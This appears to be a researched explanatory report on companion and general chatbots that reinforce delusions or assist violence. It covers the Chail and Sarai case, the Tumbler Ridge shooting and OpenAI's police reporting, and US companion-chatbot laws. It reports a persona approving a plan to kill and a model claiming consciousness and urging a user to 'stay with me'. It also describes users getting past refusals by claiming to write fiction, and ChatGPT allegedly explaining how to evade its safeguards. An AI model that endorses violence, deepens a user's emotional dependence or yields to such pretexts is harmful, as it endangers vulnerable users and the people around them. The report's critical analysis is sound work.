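In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be roughly 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15%, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

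These figures come from OpenAI's reading of messages, and nobody diagnosed the users. They also don't show whether the chatbot caused any symptoms. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic for reasons unrelated to it. The estimate does show that even a rare failure could affect many vulnerable people.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. However, it has not committed to particular statistics (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

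### A romantic persona that confirms a mission

A companion chatbot has instructions to play a character, and the company behind it earns more if users stay attached to that character. In a romantic role, affectionate, supportive replies come naturally, while telling the user that his plan is wrong may seem out of character. Sarai's approval of Chail's purpose shows how an affectionate persona can endorse a plan to kill.

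The simplest remedy, reminding users that they are talking to a machine, would probably have done little for Chail. Sarai had told him it was a robot, and he still expected to join it after death. A better rule might let the character remain affectionate but forbid it to approve of violence, and make the app drop the role when a user talks about killing or dying. Companies could test such a rule by replaying conversations like Chail's.

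General assistants seem to handle romantic delusions better than grandiose or messianic ones. In psychosis-bench, the average score for confirming the delusion was 0.74 in the romantic stories and 1.13 in the grandiose or messianic ones. Chail's conversations combined both themes, and the benchmark did not test any companion apps.

Newer models also claim to be conscious less often. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had research assistants read long test conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One reported that GPT-4o had claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me". Their comments on GPT-5 were more favourable, although one described a reply that corrected and reinforced a delusion in the same sentence. However, more capable models can be less reserved. In DelusionEval, relationship talk appeared in 27.0% of replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and 13.6%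 of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Changing or removing a persona is hardest on people who already depend on it. In February 2023 Replika suddenly stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role play. Some users described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of a Replika forum posted information about suicide helplines. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change. Users protested in a similar way in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and OpenAI soon gave paying users the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

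To a psychotic user, a sudden change in a companion chatbot's behaviour could seem to confirm that someone has kidnapped or silenced the companion. Giving advance notice and gradually reducing romantic replies would probably be safer, but there is little evidence on how to do this. A gradual change also leaves the chatbot's risky behaviour in place for longer.

### Yielding to a fictional pretext

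Developers want chatbots to help novelists, so a claim to be writing fiction can legitimately change the answer, but the chatbot cannot check the claim. Roberts took advantage of this by telling DeepSeek he was writing fiction after it had refused his first request.

The fictional frame can also come from the model. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote out before answering. This reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role play. When one user discussed AI sentience, the model wrote that it should not claim to be scientifically sentient but was "alive" within the story through the user's love, though the user may not have known that the model was treating the conversation as a story.

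One remedy is for a chatbot to judge a reply by what someone could do with it if the user's stated reason were false. It could then help a novelist with a murderer's motives and fear but leave out practical details that would work in real life. It should also consider its earlier refusals, so that it does not treat a request for a killer's advice as innocent just because the user mentions a book one message later.

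Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes restrictions OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI said these measures would start to take effect within weeks, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

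Tests published earlier in 2026 found that many chatbots helped users plan violent attacks even without a pretext. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Desmarais (2026) reports that they collected more than 700 responses across nine scenarios. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists ten chatbots, including DeepSeek and Replika.

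The prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist language. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten chatbots still helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged an attack, doing so in 76% of responses.

More recent tests have also found weaknesses. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the group Tech Against Terrorism. Meyer's (2026) *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* describes how federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Neither result shows how much the answers would have helped a real attacker, who might have found the same information elsewhere.

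Few tests cover someone like Dadig, who wanted encouragement rather than instructions. An exception is the Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which examines how 11 chatbots respond when a user has a grievance. Jankowicz (2026) discusses the benchmark with one of its developers in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*.

Stricter rules will make chatbots less useful to honest people. A historian researching a massacre and a survivor trying to understand one will get vaguer answers under OpenAI's new limits. If a chatbot refuses to discuss violence at all, a patient with intrusive thoughts about hurting a child may conclude that the thoughts are dangerous.

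### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Because each reply depends on the whole conversation, a chatbot that has affirmed a user's beliefs for 300 messages is unlikely to start disputing them. Developers have also done much of their safety testing on short exchanges. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long ones.

Moore and colleagues measured the effect of a longer chat history by adding earlier messages from the same logs. With 350 extra messages, the chatbot failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. For GPT-5.4, an extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points and relationship talk by about six. The model also discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

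They then controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour in the conversation, and the conversation's length still had an effect. Their test did not include memory of earlier conversations, which could make the problem worse. Chail and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages, far more than the test covered.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. This may be consistent with the later findings, because the results OpenAI published in detail concerned requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide, which are easier to recognise than a delusion that has grown over several weeks.

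Companies can train models on longer conversations, prompt users to take breaks or pass a worrying conversation to a safer model. They can also have a separate program read the conversation and adjust the replies. In *AI Psychosis*, which used simulated users, delusional language escalated less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of the user's delusions. The method still needs a trial with people.

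Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) says that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Ending the chat would stop the accumulated conversation from influencing further replies. But it could also abandon a frightened person at a bad moment, and anyone determined to continue could open another chatbot.

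### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a call to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to report it to the police. They saw a breach of OpenAI's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a report. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she returned with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her as the shooter.

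OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users some months before the letter. A user no longer has to reveal the target, method and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it now. The new criteria cannot help with older cases unless someone reviews the accounts the company has already banned. The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

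OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the revised procedure in April. Software flags conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the most serious cases are investigated further. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September. The company said the reports were helping to disrupt violent plans, but Rijo notes that it did not say how many had led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier periods.

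A report can lead to a user's detention, as in one case that OpenAI cited. Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, nobody could tell from those messages whether he was writing a story that the chatbot had suggested.

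British Columbia and a local school district sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it should have warned the police, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*. Therapists in California already have a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But that duty is usually to protect an identifiable victim, and a therapist knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's staff knew the shooter only from her messages.

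Other allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers a journalist's finding that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) adds an allegation that ChatGPT joined in violent fantasies. If these reports are right, calling the police would have addressed only part of the failure.

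### Why an accurate detector still accuses innocent people

Attackers are so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag people who are not planning anything. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90% of them and one in 1,000 of everyone else. Human reviewers then escalate 90% of the real cases it flagged and dismiss 99% of the false ones.

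| | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Reported to police | 81 | About 1,000 |

Police would receive about 1,080 reports, and more than nine in ten would be wrong. For even half to be right, the software and reviewers together would have to report fewer than one innocent user in a million to police. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its mental health work and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

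A company that demands stronger evidence before making a report will make fewer false reports but miss more attackers. OpenAI made just over 200 reports in three months, which suggests a strict threshold. Outsiders can't judge whether it is reporting the right cases without knowing what happened after each report and after each decision not to report.

A false report wastes police time and may also be dangerous, because a man who believes the police are persecuting him could become violent when officers arrive. Monitoring may also let strangers read conversations that users thought were private. People who fear this may stop admitting to violent thoughts, including those whom a good answer would have calmed.

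Reporting would also miss some of the most dangerous delusions. Chail told Sarai whom he meant to kill, but Soelberg's published chats contain no plan to kill his mother. OpenAI announced in April that adult users like him would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it could alert. But the person closest to a paranoid user may be the one he fears. An alert to Soelberg's mother might have warned her, but it might also have convinced him that she was spying on him.

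### What the law requires of companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

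California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit content from them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

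SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which arguably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship, so it fits Replika more clearly than ChatGPT.

Either law would have required an operator to respond when Chail wrote that he wanted to die, and a referral to a crisis line might have interrupted the conversation. But neither law requires a company to detect delusions or plans to hurt someone else, so his statement that he was an assassin would not have triggered any duty.

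Other governments have considered going further. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would make companies watch for emotional dependence and have a human take over when a user talks about suicide. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia has asked the Canadian government to amend the criminal law to hold AI companies accountable. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, which the company is contesting, according to a later Canadian Press report (2026).

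Legislators and companies have concentrated on children. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that the company automatically gives this version to anyone its software estimates to be under 18. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested it and found failures in five key areas. Even a better version would have made little difference in most of the criminal cases, because Chail, Whittemore, Dadig and Soelberg were adults when they used their chatbots, and Roberts was within days of turning 18.
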